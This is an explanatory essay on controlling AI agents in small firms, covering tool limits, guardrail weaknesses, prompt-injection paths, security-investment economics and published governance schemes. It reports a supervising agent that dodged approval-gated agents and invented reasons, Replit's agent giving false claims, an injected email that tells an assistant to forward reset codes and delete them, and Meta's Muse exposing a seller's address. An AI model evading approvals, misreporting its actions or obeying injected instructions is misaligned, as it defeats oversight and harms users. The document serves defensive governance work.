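Limiting an agent's tools can even make it work better. Galarza (2026), in *Governing AI Agents Without Killing Them*, describes a consulting business run with several agents. At first, a supervising agent had access to every tool. It sometimes picked a vaguely similar tool instead of the right one, and the long tool list took up space the model needed for the task. Galarza now gives the email agent only email tools and the calendar agent only calendar tools. This restriction takes almost no effort, and an agent can't get around it by arguing because it can't call a tool it doesn't have.

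### Fix the tool or wrap it

A developer who posts as chrisjj objects to putting checks around agents at all. If any other program were likely to produce damaging output, chrisjj wrote in *How do you authorize AI agent actions in production?* (2026), the obvious answer would be "Fix the program." An employee of keypost.ai, which sells a policy layer, replied that nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so companies need a check while the agent runs.

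Both are partly right, because an agent consists of a model and its tools, and only the tools can be fixed in chrisjj's sense. Schulhoff says "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." The founders can't stop the model from occasionally choosing the wrong email account, but they can rewrite the email tool, as Galarza did, so that it has no default sender and fails unless the agent names one. Reddy and colleagues' retail tests, where separate gates didn't help, also support fixing the tool where possible.

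Other companies wrote the remaining tools. The founders can't change how their bank's software handles a payment, so they have to enforce any rule about payments before a request reaches that software.

### Guardrails and the people who sell them

Vendors often use the word "guardrail" for a classifier that scans an agent's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. Schulhoff argues that guardrails don't work and make their buyers overconfident. Vendors usually test them on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models. When Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let attackers adapt to each defence, the attackers broke every defence tested.

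Willison (2025) similarly argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a guardrail that catches 99%, the attacker needs 100 attempts to reach a similar chance (63%).

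Generic guardrails can also check for the wrong problems. *AI Guardrails Are Useless* (Pelaseyed, 2026) reports testing more than 50 agents and almost never finding weaknesses that an off-the-shelf guardrail would have caught. One might stop an AI insurance agent from revealing its instructions, which is embarrassing, but not from giving unlicensed insurance advice, which could lead to fines and lawsuits.

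These are good arguments against buying a text scanner to stop determined attackers. They don't apply to fixed rules, which block the same action however many times it is tried. They also matter less for accidents, since an agent that misreads a request isn't trying to get past the classifier. Claude Code's classifier is worth having even if a skilled attacker could defeat it, because it caught most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's August test.

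A home-made rule can give false assurance too. After finding that the model sometimes made up email addresses, Galarza wrote a short check to block them. The published version rejects addresses at placeholder domains such as "example.com" and any address without an @ sign. It would let through a made-up address at a real company, or an attacker's own address. Checking addresses against the customer list would catch both.

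Schulhoff also thinks vendors create much of the demand, and describes a typical sale while admitting that the account is somewhat speculative. A vendor runs automated attacks on a company's AI models, and the attacks succeed, as they do against every model. The alarmed security chief asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail. The demonstration doesn't show how much harm a successful attack would do. If the attacker can only make a drafting agent write something rude, the founders have learned little about their risk.

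Statistics about breaches can mislead in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach in 2025 had no access controls on their AI systems. If 97% of all organisations lacked those controls, the figure would be no evidence that the controls help. Independent evidence on costs is also scarce. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 papers, about a fifth of those it examined, reported a defence's security, speed, usefulness and cost together.

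The critics have commercial interests too. Schulhoff sells courses and security testing, and Pelaseyed's company sells an alternative to the products he criticises. Schulhoff also concedes that monitoring is useful and that an email agent, which is what the two founders have, can be tricked into leaking data.

Products that promise to control everything have another drawback. Andrea argues in *Your agent doesn't need one security tool that does everything* that such a tool must hook into running programs and read encrypted traffic, which gives it the same deep access the company wanted to deny the agent. Andrea works on a narrower product, but the argument is still sound. A two-person company that used such a tool would be trusting the vendor with every machine it owns.

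### Rules that people avoid

Heavy controls can also push people towards tools that nobody monitors, an argument Galarza credits to a writer named Leigh. Some survey evidence supports this. Nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools despite a ban and possible discipline, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. In a survey by PagerDuty, a software vendor, 39% said they would rather use AI secretly than risk being told it wasn't allowed. The company then loses its records as well as its controls. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* notes that when an employee uses a personal account, there is no log to investigate after a breach.

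However, these surveys asked mostly about bans on AI tools, and a check that blocks one payment in fifty is much less annoying than a ban. Thomson Reuters advises pairing technical limits with approved tools that meet the same need, because limits alone may lead people to hide their AI use even more.

The problem is also worse in large companies: PagerDuty's figure was 47% in companies with revenue of a billion dollars or more, compared with 39% overall. Two founders have nobody to hide from, but they can switch off their own checks when they are in a hurry, as many Claude Code users do. It isn't worth setting up a control that they would disable in the first busy week.

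Controls can also fail without obvious signs. When Galarza required approval for certain tools, the supervising agent stopped giving work to the agent that had them and made up reasons for not doing so. The approval step seemed to work, and Galarza discovered the problem only by reading records of the agents' runs.

### Harmless tools that make a harmful path

An agent can be tricked into stealing data even if each of its tools looks harmless. Willison warns that this can happen when an agent can read private data, read content from strangers, and send information out. In Willison's example, an email asks an assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to an attacker and then delete them. The case for doing without controls usually considers one tool at a time, so it can miss this risk.

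The founders' email agent already has two of these abilities, and letting it send replies would give it the third. If it can only label and archive messages, an attacker who takes it over can hide a message but has no obvious way to get data out.

Separate agents help only if they stay separate. Suppose the email agent saves summaries of customer complaints in a shared folder, and the coding agent reads that folder to find bugs. The coding agent also has the database password and web access. A stranger's email can now influence an agent that can leak the customer database, although neither agent seemed risky when the founders set it up.

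They don't necessarily need a policy product for this. Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether, for example by taking away the coding agent's web access or its password. A company that needs all three abilities has a much stronger reason to pay for a rule that uses the agent's history.

Harmless calls can also waste money. A developer in *Where do you draw the line when agents can call real tools?* (2026) described a job that got stuck in a loop of cheap reads and model calls until it had cost about 20 times the estimate. No single call was dangerous, so checking each one would not have stopped the job. The developer now gives every job a fixed budget and stops it at the limit. This has caught other faults too, since jobs that overspend usually have something else wrong with them.

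### A gate can wait, but a record can't

In the same discussion, a developer posting as MchineArenaDev made the best argument for some logging from the start. A company can add a check to a running system next year and lose nothing by waiting, but it can't go back and record what its agents did this year. The developer recommends recording whom the agent acted for and the reason it gave from the first day, because people tend to leave these out and later wish they had them.

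The agent's stated reason may be wrong, as the false claims of Replit's agent showed, but it is still useful because it shows what information the agent was working from. If an email agent archived a complaint "because the sender is a known advertiser", the founders know to check the list of advertisers.

This argument supports keeping an ordinary log rather than an immutable one. A hash chain added later can't prove that earlier entries weren't altered before it was added, but a company whose agents only draft text and sort email is unlikely to need that proof.

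A useful log can also be small. Galarza's email agent records ten things about each decision, including the sender, the category it chose, its confidence and what it did with the message. That is enough to list every email the agent archived last week and see which decisions it was unsure about.

### Pricing three agents

The founders can compare the cost of a control with the expected loss, which is the chance of an incident multiplied by the incident's cost. An agent with a 5% chance each year of causing a $2,000 loss has an expected loss of $100 a year. A control that costs more than $100 a year to prevent that loss will, on average, cost more than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

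Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how far below the expected loss a company should stop. The model is well known, and Gordon recalled in Smith Brain Trust (2022) that the Better Business Bureau, an American non-profit, had recommended it to small businesses. The net benefit of spending z dollars on extra security is:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Here v is the chance of a loss without the extra spending, S(z, v) is the chance that remains after it, and L is the size of the loss. (In the original paper, L already includes the chance that a threat arises, and v is the chance that the threat succeeds. This section uses the simpler version from Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, where v is the whole chance of an incident.)

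Each further dollar spent on controls usually prevents less loss than the one before, so a company should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without that spending.

The next table applies this ceiling to three agents. All of the inputs are illustrative guesses.

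| Agent | Chance of a loss per year (v) | Size of the loss (L) | Expected loss (vL) | Ceiling (vL/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note summariser | 0.05 | $2,000 | $100 | $37 |
| Coding agent | 0.05 | $1 million | $50,000 | $18,400 |
| Payments agent | 0.04 | $5 million | $200,000 | $73,600 |

If the founders' time is worth 60 dollars an hour, the summariser's spending ceiling covers 37 minutes of it a year. They could use that time to check which folders the agent can read, but installing a policy layer would waste money.

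The ceiling is a maximum, and the best amount is often much lower. It depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. One of Gordon and Loeb's curves is S = v/(αz + 1), where a larger α means that each dollar achieves more. Suppose that 5,000 dollars would halve the risk and 10,000 would cut it to a third, so that α is 1/5,000. The best spending is then:

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

This gives about 10,800 dollars for the coding agent and 26,600 for the payments agent. For the summariser the formula gives a negative number, so the founders should spend nothing, because the first dollar would prevent only two cents of expected loss and later dollars even less. On this curve, no agent with an expected loss below 5,000 dollars justifies any extra spending.

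*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a more recent paper, models firms that deploy AI and also finds that spending nothing can be the best choice. In its model, a firm should spend money on AI-specific defence only if the size of the possible loss multiplied by the AI's capability exceeds a threshold. A company could therefore be right to spend nothing today but need to start spending after it switches to a more capable model, even if the agent's task stays the same.

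Gordon and Loeb's model treats the loss, L, as fixed, but some of the cheapest measures reduce it. If the founders keep backups under a separate login, a deleted database might cost them 100,000 dollars instead of a million. The coding agent's expected loss would then fall to 5,000 dollars, the point on the curve above where extra spending stops being worthwhile. A company should make backups and set spending caps before it works out whether a policy layer would save more than it costs.

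With Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, the best amount to spend can also fall to zero for the most exposed systems, because protecting them costs too much. In their example, a company with 400,000 dollars at stake should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can send anything anywhere may be in the upper range. Removing one of those abilities would probably help more than paying for checks on the agent.

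### What approvals cost

The founders' time can easily be the largest expense. The estimates below assume 250 working days a year and a rate of 60 dollars an hour, and the numbers of approvals are again guesses.

| Agent | Approvals per day | Minutes each | Cost per year | Expected loss per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note summariser | 5 | 1 | $1,250 | $0.08 |
| Coding agent | 100 | 1 | $25,000 | $2 |
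| Payments agent | 20 | 3 | $15,000 | $40 |

The last column is the yearly expected loss divided by the number of approvals. Each approval of the summariser's actions costs a dollar and prevents at most eight cents of expected loss.

For the coding agent, each review costs one dollar with two dollars at stake, so it pays only if the reviewer catches more than half of the dangerous actions. The testers in Anthropic's August experiment caught 13.6%, partly because of approval fatigue. At that rate, reviews would cost 25,000 dollars a year and save about 6,800. The founders would do better to review only the few riskiest commands and let a sandbox or classifier handle the rest.

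Payments are different because a three-minute review costs $3 and $40 is at stake. The reviewer has to catch only one in thirteen bad payments for the review to cover its cost, which even a fairly careless reviewer might do.

These figures leave out the time lost to being interrupted. A programmer who has to stop a hundred times a day loses more than a hundred minutes, so the case against approving every command is even stronger.

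### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The biggest problem is that nobody knows v. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, and Darapaneni and colleagues write that no one has measured the harm per unreviewed action for agents in real use. If the coding agent's chance of a serious incident is 1% a year instead of 5%, its ceiling drops to about $3,700. At 20%, the ceiling is $73,600, the same as for the payments agent.

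A small company can't tell from its own experience how likely an incident is. If the true chance is 5% a year and 20 companies each run a coding agent for a year, there is still a 36% chance that none of them has an incident. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest logging an agent's actions for a week and classifying each as correct or harmful. That is a good way to measure common small mistakes, but a week of logs will almost certainly not include a rare mistake like deleting the database.

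The ceiling doesn't always apply, because it assumes that extra security has no fixed costs, and a policy layer takes time to set up. Suppose setting one up for the coding agent costs 10,000 dollars on top of the 10,800 calculated above. The total of 20,800 dollars is over the ceiling, but the spending prevents about 34,200 dollars of expected loss, so the company still comes out ahead.

The rule also fails for some risks. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for every curve that met their conditions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that it doesn't, using threats that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. Suppose that spending 50,000 dollars would eliminate the coding agent's risk, and that spending a smaller amount z leaves a risk of v(1 − z/50,000)². The best spending is then 25,000 dollars, half the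 expected loss. (Gordon and Loeb's exact conditions require an exponent slightly above 2, which puts the best spending just under half.) Willemson also relaxed one of those conditions and found curves where the best spending approaches the entire expected loss.

Mathematicians later proved that the 37% rule holds for a wide range of curves, so it remains a reasonable first guess. But it is a poor guide to controls that remove a risk entirely, such as disconnecting an agent from the internet.

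The model also leaves out attackers who respond to incentives. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. With such an attacker, the Gordon-Loeb figure is too low over a broad range of cases, and the defender's best spending can be as high as the whole potential loss. This matters much more for a payments agent, which thieves have a strong incentive to attack, than for one that summarises meetings.

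Expected loss is also a poor measure of the risk of ruin. It treats a 5% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50,000. A large company can treat them the same way, but losing $1 million would put two founders with $300,000 in the bank out of business. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses for this reason and noted that a risk-averse company should spend more than their model recommends. Insurance or a hard spending cap might help the founders more than a better policy layer because it directly limits the worst outcome.

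### Losses that other people bear

So far, L has included only the company's own losses. But the deletion also hurt PocketOS's customers, and the false police tip could have misdirected a murder investigation with very little loss to Anthropic. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing harm to others.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) called this "rational underinvestment". Gordon and colleagues later extended their model by adding outsiders' losses to the company's own. If an incident with the coding agent would cost the company a million dollars and its customers another two million, the ceiling for society is about 55,200 dollars, three times the company's own. The low-stakes label can also be wrong. A summariser that handles a client's confidential merger talks might put only 2,000 dollars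 of the founders' money at risk but millions of the client's.

Herley's argument implies that controls have such side effects too. When a security department makes 500 employees click through warnings, the time they lose doesn't appear in its budget. A fair calculation has to include both the time that controls take from other people and the harm that agents do to them.

Customers can't see how much a supplier spends on security, so they can't easily choose safer suppliers. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada model, firms spend too little on security as a result. A regulator can correct this underspending by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses.

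A small company can do something similar by contract. If the founders agree to compensate customers for damage their agents cause, the customers' potential two-million-dollar loss becomes part of the company's L, and spending up to the higher ceiling can be in the founders' interest. But the promise is worth only what the company can pay. A company with 200,000 dollars and no insurance would still leave its customers to bear most of a two-million-dollar loss.

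## Three schemes for matching controls to risk

Gordon and Loeb's calculation requires the probability of an incident, which companies rarely know. Three published schemes for choosing controls work without it. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for corporate security teams starts from what an agent can do before anyone else has to make a decision. Singapore's 2026 framework combines a list of risk factors with human approval. The US government's system, which predates today's agents by two decades, starts from how much harm a failure would cause.

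### What each scheme measures

OpenAI defines three measures. An agent's reachable surface is every system and record it can access, everything it can do there, and everywhere it can send data. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still cause with enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can bring about before another independent decision.

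The agent that tries to renew a subscription shows why these differ. It processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, so a payment check could let the renewal through. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do. Its maximum completed effect is therefore a binding contract. If someone else has to approve new commitments, the maximum drops to paying an approved invoice, even though the agent can reach the same systems. Letting the agent pay only invoices with a matching purchase order would probably enforce this.

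The guide has no levels or scores, so two security teams could reach different conclusions about the same agent. It is also only advisory, and it comes from a company that sells agents.

Singapore's scheme is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. It sorts risk factors by whether they make a failure worse or more likely.

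| Makes a failure worse | Makes a failure more likely |
|---|---|
| Work that tolerates few errors | Freedom to choose its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data | A complex task |
| Access to outside systems | Exposure to outside systems and their content |
| Power to change data, or a wide range of actions | An agent that another company supplies or runs |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | Several agents that interact |

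IMDA gives no formula for combining these. It recommends limiting what the agent can access, giving it fixed procedures for routine tasks and isolating risky work. It prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. It then recommends that a person approve actions at chosen checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and anything irreversible. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications.

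Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reported in October that the government was considering how to strengthen its existing rules for agents. The financial regulator is going further with what amounts to a policy enforcement layer and an audit log for payments. It is working with banks and AI firms on a system that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keeps auditable records, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

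The US scheme is based on FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard. It rates the harm from losing each of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low impact if the harm is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three. That rating determines its baseline, a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The low baseline has roughly 150 controls, the moderate one 290 and the high one 370. Federal agencies have to use these baselines, and companies can choose to.

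NIST adapts the baselines to particular technologies through "overlays", and in August 2025 it proposed a set for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together, but includes no draft of either. The only overlay with a published outline is for predictive AI. (The project was renamed in October, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) For now, an agency that deploys an agent must use the ordinary baselines.

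### An agent that drafts replies, then sends them

Suppose a company gets 200 customer cases a day. An agent reads each case, looks up the customer's records and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends. After a few months the company wants the agent to send the replies itself.

OpenAI discusses almost the same agent and finds risk even at the drafting stage, because the agent reads sensitive records. An employee who approves the message can't undo that reading or block the other ways data could leave. If the agent can also open web pages, a hidden instruction in a customer's email might get it to put private details into a web address that an attacker controls. The company should limit what data the agent can read and how data can leave before considering the sending step.

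The next table shows what each scheme would probably require. The US row assumes that the company rates its customer records as moderate impact.

| Scheme | While the agent drafts | When it starts sending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limits on the records it reads and on other routes out | An independent check before it contacts a customer, a written list of likely failures and abuses, and a tested way to stop it |
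| Singapore | Least privilege, testing and logs | A new review and, if the company follows IMDA's example, a person's approval for each message |
| US moderate baseline | Least privilege, control over where data flows, and logs that few administrators manage | Usually the same baseline, plus an analysis of how the change affects security |

The schemes differ on who should make the decision. IMDA's checkpoints require a person. If the company required approval for every message, an employee would still have to read every draft, as one does now. At a minute each, the 200 approvals would take three hours and twenty minutes a day, and approval fatigue would soon make them less useful. IMDA says an organisation "can include" checkpoints, so the company could reserve them for unusual messages.

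OpenAI's "independent check" seems to allow more use of software. Its guide describes fixed policies that block unapproved destinations, and warns against relying only on a second model's advice to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. If so, fixed rules could release routine replies and send the rest to an employee.

Two rules would provide most of the protection. The agent could open only the case it is answering, and it could write only to the address in that customer's file, even if the message gives a different one. A hidden instruction then couldn't make it send one customer's records to another. An hourly limit on emails would also help, because without one, an agent that can send a single email without approval can send one to every customer. Any assessment of OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" therefore has to include the whole series of emails.

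These rules don't check what the message says. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes how Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge. The buyer may well have been the right person to write to, in which case a rule on recipients would not have helped. A person or a classifier checking the message might have flagged the address.

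The US scheme's requirements may change the least, even though the agent can now do much more. Its levels depend on the information involved and the harm a failure would cause, and the customer records are as sensitive as before. The company could argue for a higher integrity rating because mistakes now reach customers directly, but otherwise the same baseline applies. NIST's agent overlays could fix this by adding controls based on what an agent is allowed to do.

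The schemes also treat logs differently. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete records of an agent's failures, and doesn't limit this to high-risk agents. OpenAI lists what to record, including who started the task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result, but doesn't ask for immutable storage. The US baselines require more protection as the impact level rises. Every system must protect its logs from unauthorised changes. At the moderate level, only some administrators may manage the logs. The high level also requires keeping them on a separate system and protecting them cryptographically, but doesn't require write-once storage.

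### Choosing a scale

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. The next table applies six possible scales to the step from drafting to sending.

| Scale | What happens when the agent starts sending | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rises | An agent can be free to plan and still be harmless in a sandbox |
| Severity of harm | Rises | Somebody has to imagine the worst outcome |
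| Reversibility | Falls sharply | Undoing an action may not undo its effects |
| Access to sensitive data | Stays the same | Misses agents that delete or pay |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Stays the same, and was already high | Misses honest mistakes |
| Need to settle disputes | Rises | Concerns proof, not prevention |

A company that ranked its agents only by access to sensitive data would see no reason to review this agent after the change. Its classification by use under the EU AI Act probably wouldn't change either. A company that ranked agents only by autonomy would notice the change, but its controls might have been too weak at the drafting stage, when the agent was already reading private records and strangers' emails.

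MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, defines autonomy more broadly. Its five "levels of agency" also take account of the agent's permissions, its data and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. According to IMDA's account, MSD was building a policy enforcement layer that had to be in place before it enabled agents at the highest levels. This order is sensible because adding the layer later would leave the most powerful agents unchecked in the meantime.

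Exposure to untrusted content deserves its own rating because it affects which kind of check a company needs. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it gave that agent a separate, selected set of data and had employees read outsiders' messages before the agent did. Employees can manage that for a demonstration, but not for 200 cases a day. The internal agents are also exposed if they archive emails or documents from outside the company.

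No single scale is enough, but the six can be used separately. Severity and reversibility are the best guides to how strict a check should be. If an agent is exposed to untrusted content, its checks have to withstand an attacker, and this favours fixed rules over a classifier. The log needs more protection when a dispute is likely.

### Why one score can hide the worst case

Suppose the customer agent writes 1,000 clumsy replies a year, each costing the company 5 dollars in extra staff time, and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the whole customer database, which would cost 5 million dollars. Both harms have an expected cost of 5,000 dollars a year, so a scheme that multiplies likelihood by impact gives them the same score. But an occasional quality check is enough for the clumsy replies, while the leak might end the company.

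Rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying them causes the same problem, since a very likely but minor harm (5 × 1) scores the same as an unlikely but severe one (1 × 5). Averaging can be worse, because an agent that performs 99 harmless kinds of action and one disastrous kind gets a low average risk score.

The US rule of taking the highest rating avoids this, because a low rating for availability can't cancel out a high one for confidentiality. But the rule can be wasteful, because one high-impact function puts all of a large system under the high baseline unless the organisation splits the system up. The US ratings also ignore likelihood.

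Rating each action separately wastes less. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, scored each type of request to its own IT helpdesk on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
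| 2 | 30% | Faults in connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

This is a good design, but the first tier looks too lax. IMDA's account says every action in it is reversible, so errors cause no lasting damage. That is true if the agent resets the wrong person's password by mistake, but not if an attacker poses as an employee to get a new password. Dayos can change the password again but can't take back whatever the attacker copied, and an audit every two weeks might find the problem long after that. Dayos may verify identities in a way the account leaves out, but the example shows why a company should ask whether it can undo the effects of an action, not just the action itself.

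Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also sets controls by action, with tiers similar to those in Claude Code's auto mode. It reads files freely, asks once per session before editing them, and lets users give standing approval for particular commands. If a user has approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version of that command also writes to an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again.

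For some actions, the enforced check and the log need different tiers as well. The next table gives four examples for the customer agent.

| Action | Enforced check | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine question | Fixed rules on recipient and volume | Ordinary, since the customer has a copy of the email |
| Delete duplicate records from the live database | A person's approval and a separate backup | Ordinary, if only the company would suffer |
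| Accept a customer's consent, in a website chat, to pay 5 dollars more a month | A light check, since the company can refund the money | Tamper-evident, since the customer may deny agreeing |
| Pay a 20,000-dollar compensation claim | A fixed limit and a person's approval | Tamper-evident, if the claimant or an insurer may question the decision |

The price increase needs the better log because the company profits from the disputed consent and may hold the only record of it. Sending the customer a transcript immediately would work about as well and cost less. Deleting records is much more dangerous, but a weaker log is enough there because the company has no reason to deceive itself about what happened.

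Some agents need both controls at full strength. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total payout. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and holds the salaries and bank details, which never reach the model. Each step, including blocked ones, goes into a tamper-proof record. Terminal 3 builds this kind of technology, so its costs may not be typical. Still, the hardware protects against a leak even if somebody takes over the agent, and employees have an interest in a reliable record of their pay.

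### When to assess an agent again

An agent's rating can become outdated. OpenAI advises companies to reassess agents that gain new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments, if the change could affect their impact. IMDA's list of reasons to reassess also includes model updates, worse performance, and changes in the business or the law.

**A new tool** can arrive without anyone in the company choosing it. For example, a supplier might update a read-only billing connection so that it can also issue refunds. OpenAI recommends blocking such a function until its owner has reviewed it. By default, MSD restricts agents built into other companies' software to that software, because actions that cross between products have been tested less.

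**A new model** should also be a trigger, but OpenAI's checklist doesn't name it. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's permission classifier a stronger model, it missed fewer dangerous actions but wrongly blocked far more authorised ones. A check that worked with one model may therefore need retesting with the next. At PwC Singapore, a central team watches for model changes and manages the updates so users don't have to.

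IMDA suggests a full review for a model update and a lighter one for small changes to a prompt. The lighter review makes sense if software enforces the important limits. But if a rule such as "never promise a refund" exists only in the prompt, someone tidying the prompt could remove the entire control by deleting one sentence.

**Wider access** is easier to assess in stages. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first only its own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile it built central logging and a way to reach approved tools, and had testers attack the safeguards. It then began extending access to other agencies. Similarly, the company with the customer agent could let the agent answer questions about opening hours for a month before it answers questions about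 bills.

An agent's access can also widen without any change to the agent. If a colleague adds medical notes to the customer files, the agent starts reading health data that day. Neither list of triggers helps unless that colleague knows the agent uses those files. An inventory of agents and the data they read, which OpenAI recommends, would help, as would a yearly review on a fixed date. AsiaOne reported in November that GovTech was building a register of the government's agents and the officers responsible for them.

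**Several agents working together** can create a risk that none of them poses alone. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks the larger refunds to protect revenue. Customers would get promises that the company doesn't keep. A more serious case is a support agent that passes summaries of strangers' emails to an agent that can make payments. The company should rate the risk of those two agents together.

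Checking every pair of agents soon becomes impractical, since five agents make 10 pairs and Stability's 26 make 325. IMDA instead recommends taint tracing, which maps where untrusted data can travel through the system. The company then has to examine only the routes that lead from untrusted data to something consequential.

### Evidence that the schemes work

Neither OpenAI nor IMDA reports that organisations following its advice suffer less harm. OpenAI's guide contains no outcome data. IMDA's case studies include savings, but no count of incidents before and after organisations followed its advice. Dayos cut its software licensing costs by 121,000 dollars a year, and Cyber Sierra's agent cut a questionnaire from more than 100 hours of work to 15 minutes. In the US, NIST hasn't yet written its agent overlays, so nobody can measure their effect.

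In October, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that no government agency there had received a report of an unsupervised AI agent carrying out a cyberattack on its systems, according to Tan. This is reassuring but weak evidence for the framework, which covers agents that organisations deploy themselves, not attacks from outside.

There is better evidence that testing finds faults. Google and three Singapore government agencies tried out an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. Records of its reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, and sometimes treated all the information it had as required. The developers could then write more specific instructions. In October IMDA released a starter kit for such tests. Chee says the kit also checks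 whether agents stay within their permissions and whether safeguards work.

Such tests can show that a control works, but not that a scheme puts the right agents under the right controls. A company could learn more about that from its own audits, although it would need large samples to detect rare errors. If Dayos's reviewer read 300 first-tier requests and found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 60 serious mistakes a year if there were 6,000 such requests.

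Dayos could also send a random tenth of its first-tier requests to an engineer for approval and see whether they led to fewer problems than the rest. If they didn't, the company would have some evidence that its first-tier requests belong in that tier.
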